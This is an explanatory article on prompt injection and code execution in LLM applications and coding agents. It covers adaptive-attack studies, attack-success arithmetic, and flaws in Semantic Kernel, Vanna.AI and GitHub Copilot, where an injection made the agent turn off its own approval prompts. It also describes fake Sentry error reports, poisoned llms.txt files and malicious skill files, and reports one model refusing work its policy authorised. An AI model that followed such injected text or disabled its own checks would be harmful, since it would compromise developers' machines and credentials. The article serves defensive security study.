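Even figures from the same company may not be comparable over time. GPT-6 Luna failed against 4.20% of indirect attacks in October, compared with 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna in August. GPT-6 Luna may be less resistant, or OpenAI may have made the test harder. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its safety benchmark scores should generally not be compared across system cards, because the graders and datasets change. The most reliable comparisons are between models tested at the same time on the same test, such as Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

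### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, researchers collect attacks in advance and run the same set on every model. This takes few resources and makes it easy to compare two versions of a model. But developers can train against known attacks, and a set that was once difficult may become too easy. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and adjusts the attack, as a real attacker would.

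*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the team used automated search and human attackers, with attacks tailored to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12.

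The original tests had therefore measured how well the defences handled attacks that weren't designed to beat them. A current model might not fail 90% of the time, since the team gave its attackers a lot of resources and tested particular defences from 2025 or earlier. But a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of security, because all 12 defences had looked promising before the team tested them.

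Guo and colleagues found a smaller version of the same effect with GPT-5-Mini-R. They hired 127 remote workers across the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to doctorates, to attack the IH-Challenge tasks. The workers could refine their attacks after each attempt. Those who succeeded against a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510, which gave them a reason to work on the hard tasks and to keep successful methods to themselves.

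The workers broke 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained GPT-5-Mini-R, even though the trained model had scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of injections. The training clearly helped, since the workers succeeded less often despite making more attempts per task. When a second copy of the model checked the replies for violations, they broke 7.1%.

The team also froze GPT-5-Mini-R and trained an automated attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose as training continued. Attackers can likewise keep practising on any model that stops learning after release.

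An adaptive test can still miss weaknesses, because its result depends on the attacker's skill, time and money. Even if 127 workers fail to break a task, a better-funded group might succeed. We therefore learn little from the word "adaptive" in a system card unless the company also describes who or what attacked the model and how many attempts they had.

### What happens after repeated attempts?

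Attackers can usually try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt may not protect an application for long. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If every attempt has the same chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9623^10, or about 32%. For a hundred attempts, it is about 98%. The table applies the same calculation to some of the other published rates.

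| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect) | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect) | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, indirect) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol, direct) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

On these assumptions, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding after about 18 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 against Astra. An improvement of this size makes attacks slower and more conspicuous, which gives the defender more time to notice them, but it doesn't stop a patient attacker if nobody is monitoring.

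We can check the formula against real attempts from the experiment with the 127 workers. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 1.5% per attempt against GPT-5-Mini, with an average of about 33 attempts per task. The formula predicts that the workers would break 39% of tasks, which is close to the 36.2% they broke. For GPT-5-Mini-R, with a success rate of 0.4% per attempt and about 52 attempts per task, it predicts 19%, noticeably more than the actual 11.7%. Part of the difference comes from rounding and from using an average number of attempts.

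One reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed in 3.77% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate would still be 3.77%, but the chance of breaking a randomly chosen scenario in 100 attempts would also be 3.77%, instead of the 98% the formula gives. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty and the attacker doesn't learn, the formula overstates the chance of breaking a scenario picked at random.

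Claude Opus 4.6's results on the graphical interface fit this pattern. The first attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success by the eighth. In the test that VentureBeat describes, the rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th attempt (57.1% with safeguards). Most of the early successes probably came from scenarios that were easy to break, while the harder ones took more attempts.

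The formula can also be too optimistic. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, which is how GPT-Red works. An attacker who can choose the target will look for the weakest scenario instead of taking a random one. On the other hand, a company that notices repeated attempts may close the account or fix the weakness before the later attempts happen.

A simple adjustment can't correct for all this. Putting OpenAI's internal rates into the formula for 15 attempts gives 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Astra. Gray Swan's estimates were 27.0% and 8.5%, so the formula is too high for Sol and too low for Astra.

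Attackers may also spread their attempts over many victims, for instance by emailing the same text to a thousand people whose assistants read their mail. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by p, even if the attempts are not independent. At the rates in OpenAI's tests, a thousand emails would succeed about 38 times against GPT-5.6 Sol and twice against Astra, even though the risk to each user is small.

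None of these values of p is the chance of a real breach. TechRepublic makes this point about the GPT-5.6 figures, which count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments. There, the attack has already reached the model, and testers choose or generate attacks they expect to be difficult. Models may also behave differently in tests. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its newer models increasingly recognise test situations and sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection.

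To estimate the chance of a breach, a developer would need to know how often attacks arrive and how often controls outside the model stop them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand of the shop's conversations contains an injection aimed at other customers' orders. The model follows 3.77% of these injections, and the outside controls block half of the resulting lookups. The shop would then have about 19 breaches per million conversations.

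## When does prompt injection lead to code execution?

If a customer gets the chat-only version of the shop's assistant to write a command that deletes every file on a server, no files are deleted. The command runs only if some component executes the text.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a prompt injection has made an application run code. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, tested one application that appeared to print lines from a file. Its developer confirmed that it couldn't execute code, so the model had made the lines up. The researchers therefore began each test with three problems that a model of that time could hardly solve without running code, such as computing the hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a random string. They continued only if the application solved at least two.

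### From the prompt to the interpreter

Version B of the shop's assistant runs scripts that the model writes to work out delivery costs:

1. A customer describes an unusual parcel and asks what delivery would cost.
2. The application inserts the question into a prompt that asks the model for a short script.
3. The model returns the script as text.
4. The application passes the script to an interpreter, a program that carries out code.
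5. The application shows the customer the result.

The attacker's text enters at step 1 and can lead to harmful actions at step 4, and no step in between checks that the script only calculates a delivery cost. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives a similar example of a website that solves maths problems by running code that a model writes. An attacker might get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

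An application can also execute model output that nobody intended as code. Microsoft (2026) found this flaw in Semantic Kernel, its own library for building agents. Its researchers built a test agent that looked up hotels. When a user named a city, the model passed the name to a search function, which inserted it into a line of Python and executed that line to filter the list of hotels. An injected prompt could make the model supply code instead of a city name, and a single prompt was enough to start a program on the machine running the agent.

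### Four conditions

For an injection to give an attacker useful code execution, four things generally have to be true:

- The application has a sink that executes text, such as a shell or an interpreter.
- The attacker can influence the model output that reaches this sink.
- No effective check stops harmful output on the way.
- The code runs with weak isolation, so it can affect something that matters.

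Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the risk in the hotel search and added a check. It rejected any line containing a name from a list of dangerous functions, and it ran the rest with Python's built-in functions removed. Microsoft's researchers still got past it, because the list was incomplete and Python has many ways to reach the same function. The fix, in version 1.39.4, permits only the kinds of expression that a filter needs, such as comparisons and arithmetic, which are much easier to list than everything an attacker might try.

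Microsoft also found a way for an injected prompt to get a script out of the cloud sandbox in which Semantic Kernel could run model-written code. A helper function copied files from the sandbox to the machine running the agent. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally made this function available to the model as a tool, and the model could choose where the file went. An injected prompt could have the model create a harmful script in the sandbox and copy it to a folder from which the machine would later run it, without the attacker having to break the sandbox. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools in version 1.71.0 and added a check on the destination for developers who call it themselves.

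### Privileges determine the damage

A script has the permissions of the process that runs it, regardless of what the system prompt allows the model to do. Tong Liu and colleagues achieved remote code execution on 16 of the 51 applications they tested. On 14 of these they could take lasting control of the server, and on four they could become root, the administrator account with access to everything. Two of the four were already running as root, and the other two had badly set file permissions.

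An attacker can do a lot of harm without root access. Most of the applications kept their OpenAI access keys in environment variables, which code running inside the application can read. The researchers also installed a vulnerable application on their own machines and used the flaw to rewrite its code. They could then change the answers that other users received or record the access keys those users typed in, so code execution on a shared server can affect every later user.

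Two of the 51 applications protected their servers by running the code in the user's browser. This slowed the first load and limited the choice of code libraries, and few developers had accepted those drawbacks.

### Tracing the paths in LLMSmith

Many applications get their sinks from a framework, so one flaw in the framework can affect every product built on it. Tong Liu and colleagues wrote LLMSmith, a tool to find such flaws by static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it.

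LLMSmith works backwards from functions that execute text. It searches the framework for files that mention these functions and identifies which functions in those files call them. It then looks for the callers of those functions in the same way, until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. The result is a call chain, a path from a developer's ordinary request to the execution of code. This method avoids analysing files that have nothing to do with execution. An existing analysis tool produced no result in 24 hours for LangChain, a popular framework that had more than 1,600 Python files. LLMSmith took less than a minute for all 11 frameworks.

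It extracted 51 call chains, which the researchers checked by hand. They counted 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Framework developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE identifiers, the standard public labels for software flaws. The detailed results place all 20 in ten frameworks, though the usual summary says 11. Auto-GPT had none that counted, because it ran code in isolated containers. Three of the 20 didn't involve prompts, since an attacker triggered them with an uploaded file or a direct request to the software.

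The researchers looked for applications likely to use the vulnerable functions, so the 51 they tested were not a random sample. They exploited 17, counting one where they reached the database instead of running code. Of the other 34, 13 were malfunctioning, ten couldn't execute code, and only the two that used the browser were known to have resisted because of protection around execution, so the 34 were not necessarily well defended. These results from 2023 and 2024 show that the flaw was common in this group, but they are weak evidence of how common it is today.

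### A chart that ran code

Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people query a database in ordinary language. Security researchers at the software company JFrog examined it expecting to find a way to inject database commands. They found that its charting feature allowed remote code execution (*When Prompts Go Rogue*, 2024).

Vanna called the model twice. The first call generated a database query to answer the user's question, which Vanna ran. The second call generated Python code to chart the results, and Vanna executed whatever code the model returned. The second prompt included both the user's question and the query from the first step, so an attacker could influence it through either one. One early attempt failed because the model's reply wasn't a valid query and the database rejected it. JFrog then found an input that passed through the query step and changed the chart code, and used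 it to list the files in a directory.

Charts were on by default in Vanna. According to *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an application was exposed if it passed outside input to Vanna's question function with charts on. A developer could easily overlook this because the users were asking about sales figures and nobody had requested a feature that runs programs. A read-only database account would have prevented changes to the data but would not have restricted the Python code.

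JFrog calls this an "integrated" prompt injection, meaning the model is connected to something that can act. It calls an injection "isolated" when the harm stays in the text. Tong Liu found the flaw independently, and it has a second identifier, CVE-2024-5826. JFrog scored its severity at 8.1 out of 10, while the LLMSmith study lists 9.8. In response to JFrog, Vanna's maintainer published a hardening guide, which left developers to secure their own applications.

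### Testing agents while they run

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, a different group, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), looked for "taint-style" vulnerabilities in agents, where untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check. Their tool, AgentFuzz, uses fuzzing, or running a program repeatedly with varied inputs to see what goes wrong.

AgentFuzz also starts at the sinks and traces call chains backwards. A language model then reads the names of the functions in a chain, guesses what the component is for and writes a request that should lead the agent to use it. AgentFuzz runs the agent with this request, records which functions it reaches and gives the request a score:

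F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S, from 0 to 10, measures how well the functions that ran match the purpose of the target component. D is 1 divided by the number of steps left between the run and the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses the same request or chain, which keeps it from getting stuck. Since D is at most 1 for a run that hasn't reached the sink, matching the purpose counts for much more than getting close in the code. AgentFuzz revises the best requests by rewording them so that the agent picks the right tool, or by changing a value so that it passes a condition in the code. It reports a flaw only when a test value reaches the sink.

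Fengyu Liu and colleagues ran the tool on 20 open-source agents with web services, each with over 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The tool examined 828 calls to sinks in the agents' code and found 34 flaws in 14 agents. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. The abstract gives the number of CVE identifiers as 23, but a later passage gives it as 27.

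Not all the flaws led to code execution. The study's list of flaws also records which ones needed added text to override the model's instructions or safety training:

| Where the attacker's text ended up | Flaws | Needed override text |
|---|---|---|
| Executed as program code | 13 | 9 |
| Executed as a system command | 5 | 3 |
| Evaluated as a template | 2 | 2 |
| Used as the address of a web request | 10 | 0 |
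| Run as a database query | 4 | 0 |

Twenty of the 34 therefore allowed some form of code execution, and the model's resistance hindered the attack in 14 of those. It did not hinder the web requests and database queries, probably because they look like an agent's normal work.

The researchers also reviewed a random sample of 83 sink calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged. In 78, users couldn't influence what reached the sink, and in four, a strict check blocked harmful input, for example by accepting only whole numbers. A dangerous function in the code is therefore weak evidence of a vulnerability by itself. AgentFuzz had missed a real flaw in the remaining call because the agent stored the attacker's text and executed it only during a later request. At that rate, there would be about ten missed flaws among all the unflagged calls, but an estimate based on one case is unreliable.

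When the researchers ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents, it reported 342 paths, but only ten were real vulnerabilities. It couldn't determine whether users controlled the value at the end of a path, and it searched for only three execution functions.

### The template-rendering flaw

A template is text with gaps for a program to fill, such as an order confirmation with a space for the customer's name. The program, called a template engine, can also evaluate expressions inside the template, for instance to add up prices. If an attacker can write part of the template, the engine may evaluate the attacker's expressions too, and in some engines these can run commands on the server. Security researchers call this server-side template injection.

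Fengyu Liu and colleagues found that prompt injection could lead to code execution in an agent that their case study doesn't name. Only AutoGPT in their list matches the agent's more than 160,000 GitHub stars. The agent had a component that filled in text templates with Jinja2, a widely used engine, and passed the model's response to Jinja2 as the template itself. An injected prompt could make the model call this component with an expression of the attacker's choosing, which Jinja2 then evaluated. The researchers reported the flaw and received a CVE identifier.

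Developers usually prevent this by writing the template themselves and passing untrusted text only as a value for one of its placeholders. The engine then prints the text without evaluating it, much as a parameterised query keeps user input out of a database command. Containers protected Auto-GPT's code-running feature in 2023, but an application that isolates the feature meant to run code can still execute untrusted text in a component that seems only to format it.

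### What have developers fixed?

Eight of the 11 framework projects replied to Tong Liu and colleagues within about two days, but fixes often took much longer. LangChain and LlamaIndex, another framework, warned developers to take care with the functions that execute code. LlamaIndex also fixed one of these functions, but the researchers later bypassed the fix through a third-party library. Some application developers added protection within two hours of a report, while seven reports were still unanswered when the study appeared.

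Later evidence is patchy. AgentFuzz found nothing in Vanna or PandasAI, a data-analysis library in which LLMSmith had found three flaws. This doesn't prove that their developers fixed the earlier problems, because AgentFuzz spent at most five minutes on each sink call. It found three new flaws in LangFlow, which was also in the earlier study. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-1040 Detail*, AutoGPT fixed a template-injection flaw in version 0.4.0, but this may not be the flaw in the case study, because the entry names a different component. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 75 open-source projects, whose developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five.

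Developers may also miss these flaws because their usual tools don't detect them. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used code scanners, don't treat a model's output as untrusted input. A scanner would flag a customer's message going straight to an interpreter, but it can't trace the message if it goes through a model first. A clean scan of version B would therefore be poor evidence that its scripts are safe.

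### Does the flaw belong to the model or the application?

Microsoft attributes both Semantic Kernel flaws to the design of the agent and its tools. In its view, the model worked as intended by turning language into tool calls, but the surrounding software should not have trusted those calls. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, similarly argue that the model usually passes an attack on to an existing weakness. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces every attack on tool execution to misplaced trust.

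Tong Liu and colleagues instead blame defects in both models and applications, since developers can't predict what a model will produce. An attack does need both a model that passes on the attacker's text and a component that executes it. But developers can fix the application much more reliably, because they can always write it so that it doesn't treat a city name as code.

Some developers had relied on the model for protection. TaskWeaver, an agent framework from Microsoft, prompted its planner to reject requests that might pose security risks. Fengyu Liu and colleagues bypassed this instruction with known override techniques and then escaped the restrictions on the code. They found that agent developers often used prompts this way even where an ordinary check in code would have worked.

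A more resistant model makes attacks less likely. All 34 flaws that AgentFuzz found came from tests with GPT-4o, and a current model would probably refuse more of the 14 attacks that needed override text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found large differences among seven models in tests that tried to make an agent send web requests of the attacker's choice. But six of the 20 code-execution flaws needed no override text. A user only had to ask the agent to use one of its own tools on a value the user supplied, and a model trained to rank conflicting instructions may detect no conflict in that request.

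A resistant model also doesn't reduce the harm when an attack succeeds. If the shop ran version B on GPT-6 Astra, successful injections would be rare, but the script would still have the same access to the server. If the shop later switched to a less resistant model, more injections would succeed, even with no change to the shop's code.

The shop could remove the sink instead. The model would extract the parcel's weight and dimensions from the customer's message, and ordinary software would check that they are plausible numbers and calculate the price. An attacker with complete control of the model could then cause a wrong quote but couldn't run a script. Fengyu Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of change wherever an application doesn't need to execute code. Coding agents do need to execute code, because their users want them to run commands.

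## Why are coding agents exposed to code execution?

A coding agent edits software and runs commands for a developer. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents need to run commands to install libraries and test their changes, so their makers have to keep command execution and try to control what input reaches it.

When one of the shop's developers asks a coding agent to fix a bug on the checkout page, the agent may read the shop's code, a customer's bug report, the error log and the documentation of a payment library. Strangers can write to several of these sources. The agent also runs on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. The security company Mindgard points out in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that such computers hold source code, cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other machines, and often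 have access to live systems. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends treating the agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer.

A coding agent therefore meets, by design, two of the four conditions for useful code execution, because it has a sink and outsiders can influence what reaches it. Whether it meets the other two, weak checks and weak isolation, depends heavily on how the developer sets it up.

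### Approvals, file access and sandboxes

The most visible check is the approval prompt, which asks the developer to approve a proposed action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks before it runs any shell command that does more than read. The developer can approve the command once or add a rule that allows similar ones. A deny rule only blocks commands whose text matches a pattern. For blocking network access, Anthropic points developers to a sandbox, which doesn't depend on how the command is worded. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that attackers could get past the command filters in nearly all the agents examined by the security company Adversa AI.

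Approval prompts also interrupt the work, and people who see many of them may stop reading them, so most products offer some automatic approval. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that accepts file edits without asking, and some agents can be set to run every action without approval. If a developer turns on that second kind of setting, the model's resistance to injection may be the only check before a command runs.

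A third setting determines where the agent can write. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can write only to the folder where the developer started it and its subfolders, although it can read files elsewhere. This protects the rest of the computer from unwanted edits. But coding agents often keep some of their configuration in the project folder, and an agent that can edit those files may be able to loosen its own restrictions.

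Claude Code has an optional sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, so developers can safely approve fewer commands by hand. The protection may fail if a program outside the sandbox acts on something the agent wrote inside it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes this weakness in leading coding agents.

### When an agent can change its own approval setting

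In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode could write files in the project folder without asking the developer. One of those files could contain a setting that turned off all approval prompts. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of the software included it.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security researcher's account, explains how this led to remote code execution. An injection in a source file, web page or tool result could make Copilot change the setting and then run commands without approval. The change took effect immediately, so the developer had no chance to review it. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. The researcher also tried hiding the injection in invisible characters. This worked several times but was less reliable, and some models weren't vulnerable to it.

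The researcher reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was already tracking it and released a fix in August. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022 as the first safe release in its series. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, which collects posts about the flaw, includes one from November 2025 by a researcher who had found a way around the fix. Microsoft patched this bypass as CVE-2025-64660.

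Microsoft could fix the flaw without making the model immune to injection, because the fault was in what the agent could edit. The Stack reports that GitHub's Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot Chat and could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, which he found the most resistant model. He concluded that developers still needed to monitor what the model did. An approval prompt can help them do that only if the agent can't turn it off.

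### A flaw in a connected tool

Developers can extend a coding agent with MCP servers, each of which adds code that may have flaws. One such server, aws-mcp-server, lets AI assistants manage services on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. It comes from the GitHub user alexei-led, not from Amazon.

Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk found that a crafted prompt could make the server run arbitrary commands on its host machine. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) classifies this as command injection, a long-known flaw where a program passes outside text to a shell without making it safe. The record rates its severity 9.6 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation when the record appeared in May 2025.

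This flaw, unlike the one involving Copilot's approval setting, was in a program that only carried out the model's requests. A developer who had configured the coding agent carefully could still have been exposed through the server. According to its description on releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-5277*, the server runs commands in a "safe containerized environment". A container can protect the rest of the machine, but the server needs cloud account credentials to work, and an attacker who can run commands where those credentials are available may be able to use them.

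Developers also have to check which package an advisory refers to. In April 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) described another command-injection flaw in a server of the same name, distributed as the package aws-mcp. That server failed to validate text properly when handling its list of allowed commands.

### Error reports that look like advice

In June 2026 the company Tenet Security described an attack on coding agents that it called "agentjacking". The attack involved Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. A website has to send these reports from its visitors' browsers, so the key for submitting them is public by design. Anyone who finds the key can submit a false report.

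Tenet Security submitted reports that imitated Sentry's own advice on fixing errors. When a developer asked a coding agent to resolve outstanding errors, the agent fetched the reports through Sentry's MCP server, treated the false advice as genuine and ran the recommended code. According to Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), such code could reach cloud keys, access tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

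*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet's attack had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This rate is far higher than in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, but Tenet designed its attack for one favourable situation, while the companies average over many. The attack is probably also harder to recognise because it suggests a repair, which is what the developer has asked the agent to find.

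Tenet found 2,388 organisations with public keys that an attacker could use to send them false reports, though some of them may not let a coding agent read their reports at all. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but that many companies is still substantial evidence that agents would act on false reports outside a laboratory.

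Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry added a filter for one specific piece of text, which may stop Tenet's original test. But an attacker can write a different report, so we shouldn't regard the flaw as patched.

Sentry's answer is easier to understand given that it can't stop accepting reports from browsers without losing much of its usefulness, and can't know what every agent will do with a report. It could label the parts that outsiders wrote, but the label would help only if agents respected it. Agent makers can require approval for commands that follow from such reports, though a developer who has just asked for a repair might well approve one. In August, Tenet announced "ghostjacking", a related technique that also uses fake reports,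 and said that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable (Coker, 2026, *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*).

### Documentation that points to the wrong software

Many software companies now publish a file called llms.txt, a short product description written for AI agents that often includes installation instructions. An agent can read it instead of searching the full documentation. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reported the findings of a Pandex research team that checked 8,565 of these files.

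The files contained 237 faulty references to software, or about one for every 36 files. Some gave a mistyped name, while others pointed to software that had moved or no longer existed. An outsider could take over some of the abandoned names and addresses. Pandex put harmless test code at places the instructions pointed to, and the first agent ran it within four minutes. Agents at Fortune 500 companies ran it too. The team also found that somebody had already used the method to distribute malware.

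This attack stretches the definition of prompt injection, because an honest company wrote the instructions and the attacker changed only what they led to. A model that prioritized its instructions perfectly could still install the wrong software, since following the product's documentation is a sensible way to do what the developer asked. No single company can patch all the files, so each publisher has to correct its own references. Until they do, a sandbox or a check on newly installed software would limit the harm, whether or not prompt injection caused it.

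### Skill files

Developers increasingly choose to give agents instructions written by strangers. A skill is a folder containing a main file of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a specialised task such as editing spreadsheets or using a payment service. The agent's system prompt lists the skill's name and a short description, and the agent loads the full instructions when it decides they are relevant. Anyone can publish a skill, and several online marketplaces distribute them.

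An attacker can therefore add a malicious line to an otherwise useful skill. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (*SKILL-INJECT*, 2026) argue that common defences are poorly suited to this case. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a product review, because a review isn't supposed to contain any, but a skill consists almost entirely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The agent therefore has to work out which of them are harmful.

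Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark, Skill-Inject, from 23 skills and 202 combinations of an injection with a user's task. In 76 combinations, the injection was obviously harmful, such as an instruction to delete the user's files or encrypt them for ransom. In the other 126, whether it was harmful depended on the situation. For example, an instruction to copy every finished document to an outside server could be a company's backup procedure or a way to steal its documents.

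The researchers tested coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in February 2026 or earlier, running each in an isolated container. Another model used the agent's final answer, its files and a record of its commands to judge whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the injection. For the ambiguous instructions, the researchers compared system prompts that had no relevant policy, prohibited the action or authorised it.

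The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. High figures are bad in the first three results columns but good in the last, because there the company has authorised the action.

| Model | Obviously harmful | Ambiguous, no policy | Ambiguous, prohibited | Ambiguous, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
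| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |

A prohibition in the system prompt reduced the rate for every model here, by more than three quarters for GPT-5.2 but only slightly for Gemini 3 Pro. Haiku had the lowest rates, but it may have avoided some attacks by getting less done. With no policy, it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus and GPT-5.2.

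Opus, by contrast, almost never carried out the ambiguous instructions when a policy authorised them, and in one recorded case it called the policy itself malicious. An agent that treats its employer's policy as an attack has not really learned to tell who is authorised to do what. A company might get better results with ordinary wording, though, because Schmotz and colleagues wrote these policies in the style of an urgent administrator's notice and admit that they didn't try hard to make them look innocent.

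When a skill put the harmful action in a separate script, the attack success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it. Across three models, the overall success rate rose from 38.7% to 52.8% when the attacker could also change the skill's description, which enters the system prompt at the start.

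The researchers also placed obviously harmful instructions at five different positions in the skill and counted an attack as successful if any one worked. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 38.9% of cases, compared with 18.3% for single runs. If the five attempts were independent, the single-run rate would imply about 64%, so assuming independence again overstates the risk. However, the 38.9% and 18.3% figures come from different sets of injections and different judges.

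These models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better, as they do on other injection tests. The attacks were also simple, and an attacker who tailored one to a particular agent might succeed more often. I would put more weight on the variation between conditions than on any single rate, because the same agent could be fairly safe or very unsafe depending on a line in its system prompt and whether the harmful step was in a script.

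### Does trusting a repository mean accepting the risk?

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, most coding agents ask whether to trust its folder. Adversa AI and Mindgard both reported what can happen after the developer agrees, and the vendors mostly replied that the developer had accepted the risk.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* examined Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. A project can include definitions of MCP servers, and all four tools could start those servers as soon as the developer trusted the folder. The servers run as ordinary programs with the developer's full permissions. A malicious server can act before the model has read anything, so this isn't prompt injection. But in both cases, it's unclear what a developer has agreed to by opening a stranger's project.

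Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to preventing. In its view, a developer who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set that boundary, but argues that the consent is poorly informed. Claude Code's earlier prompt warned developers about MCP servers and let them disable the servers. The version that Adversa AI tested asked only whether developers had created the project or trusted it. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's servers, but Adversa AI found that the project's own settings could grant that approval in advance.

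Gemini CLI listed the servers by name and Cursor CLI gave a general warning about them, while Copilot CLI didn't mention them. All four prompts defaulted to "yes". SecurityWeek compares Claude Code's prompt to a browser security warning that nearly everyone clicks through.

Mindgard found that once a developer had trusted a folder, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI kept treating it as trusted even after someone changed its configuration files. A developer might approve a harmless project in January and in July run a malicious change made by a contributor who joined in between. Mindgard reported this to all three vendors in February 2026, and none treated it as a vulnerability. Anthropic expected developers to rely on code review, OpenAI worried that repeated approval prompts would tire people out, and Google called the behaviour intended.

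The vendors have a point, because running a stranger's project was risky long before coding agents existed. Its build scripts can also contain malicious code, and no trust prompt can make a malicious project safe for someone determined to run it. Anthropic also applies its rule fairly consistently, since it fixes flaws that let a project avoid the trust prompt, such as the one described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068*, which it fixed in version 2.1.84 of Claude Code.

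But the argument about tired developers is weak for configuration files, which change rarely. An agent could store a fingerprint of the files when the developer approves them and ask again only if the fingerprint changes. Mindgard notes that Codex already computes one. VS Code asks for confirmation when a server's configuration changes, and Cursor fixed a similar flaw within 13 days of learning about it in 2025. Developers can hardly have accepted a change that nobody showed them, and vendors can show it with little effort.

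The reply is even weaker for build servers, the machines that test and package code automatically. Claude Code runs there without a terminal, so the trust prompt never appears. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that a change proposed by an outside contributor could then supply the malicious configuration. Whoever set up the build server chose to run the agent on outsiders' code, but no one reviews each change before the agent loads it.

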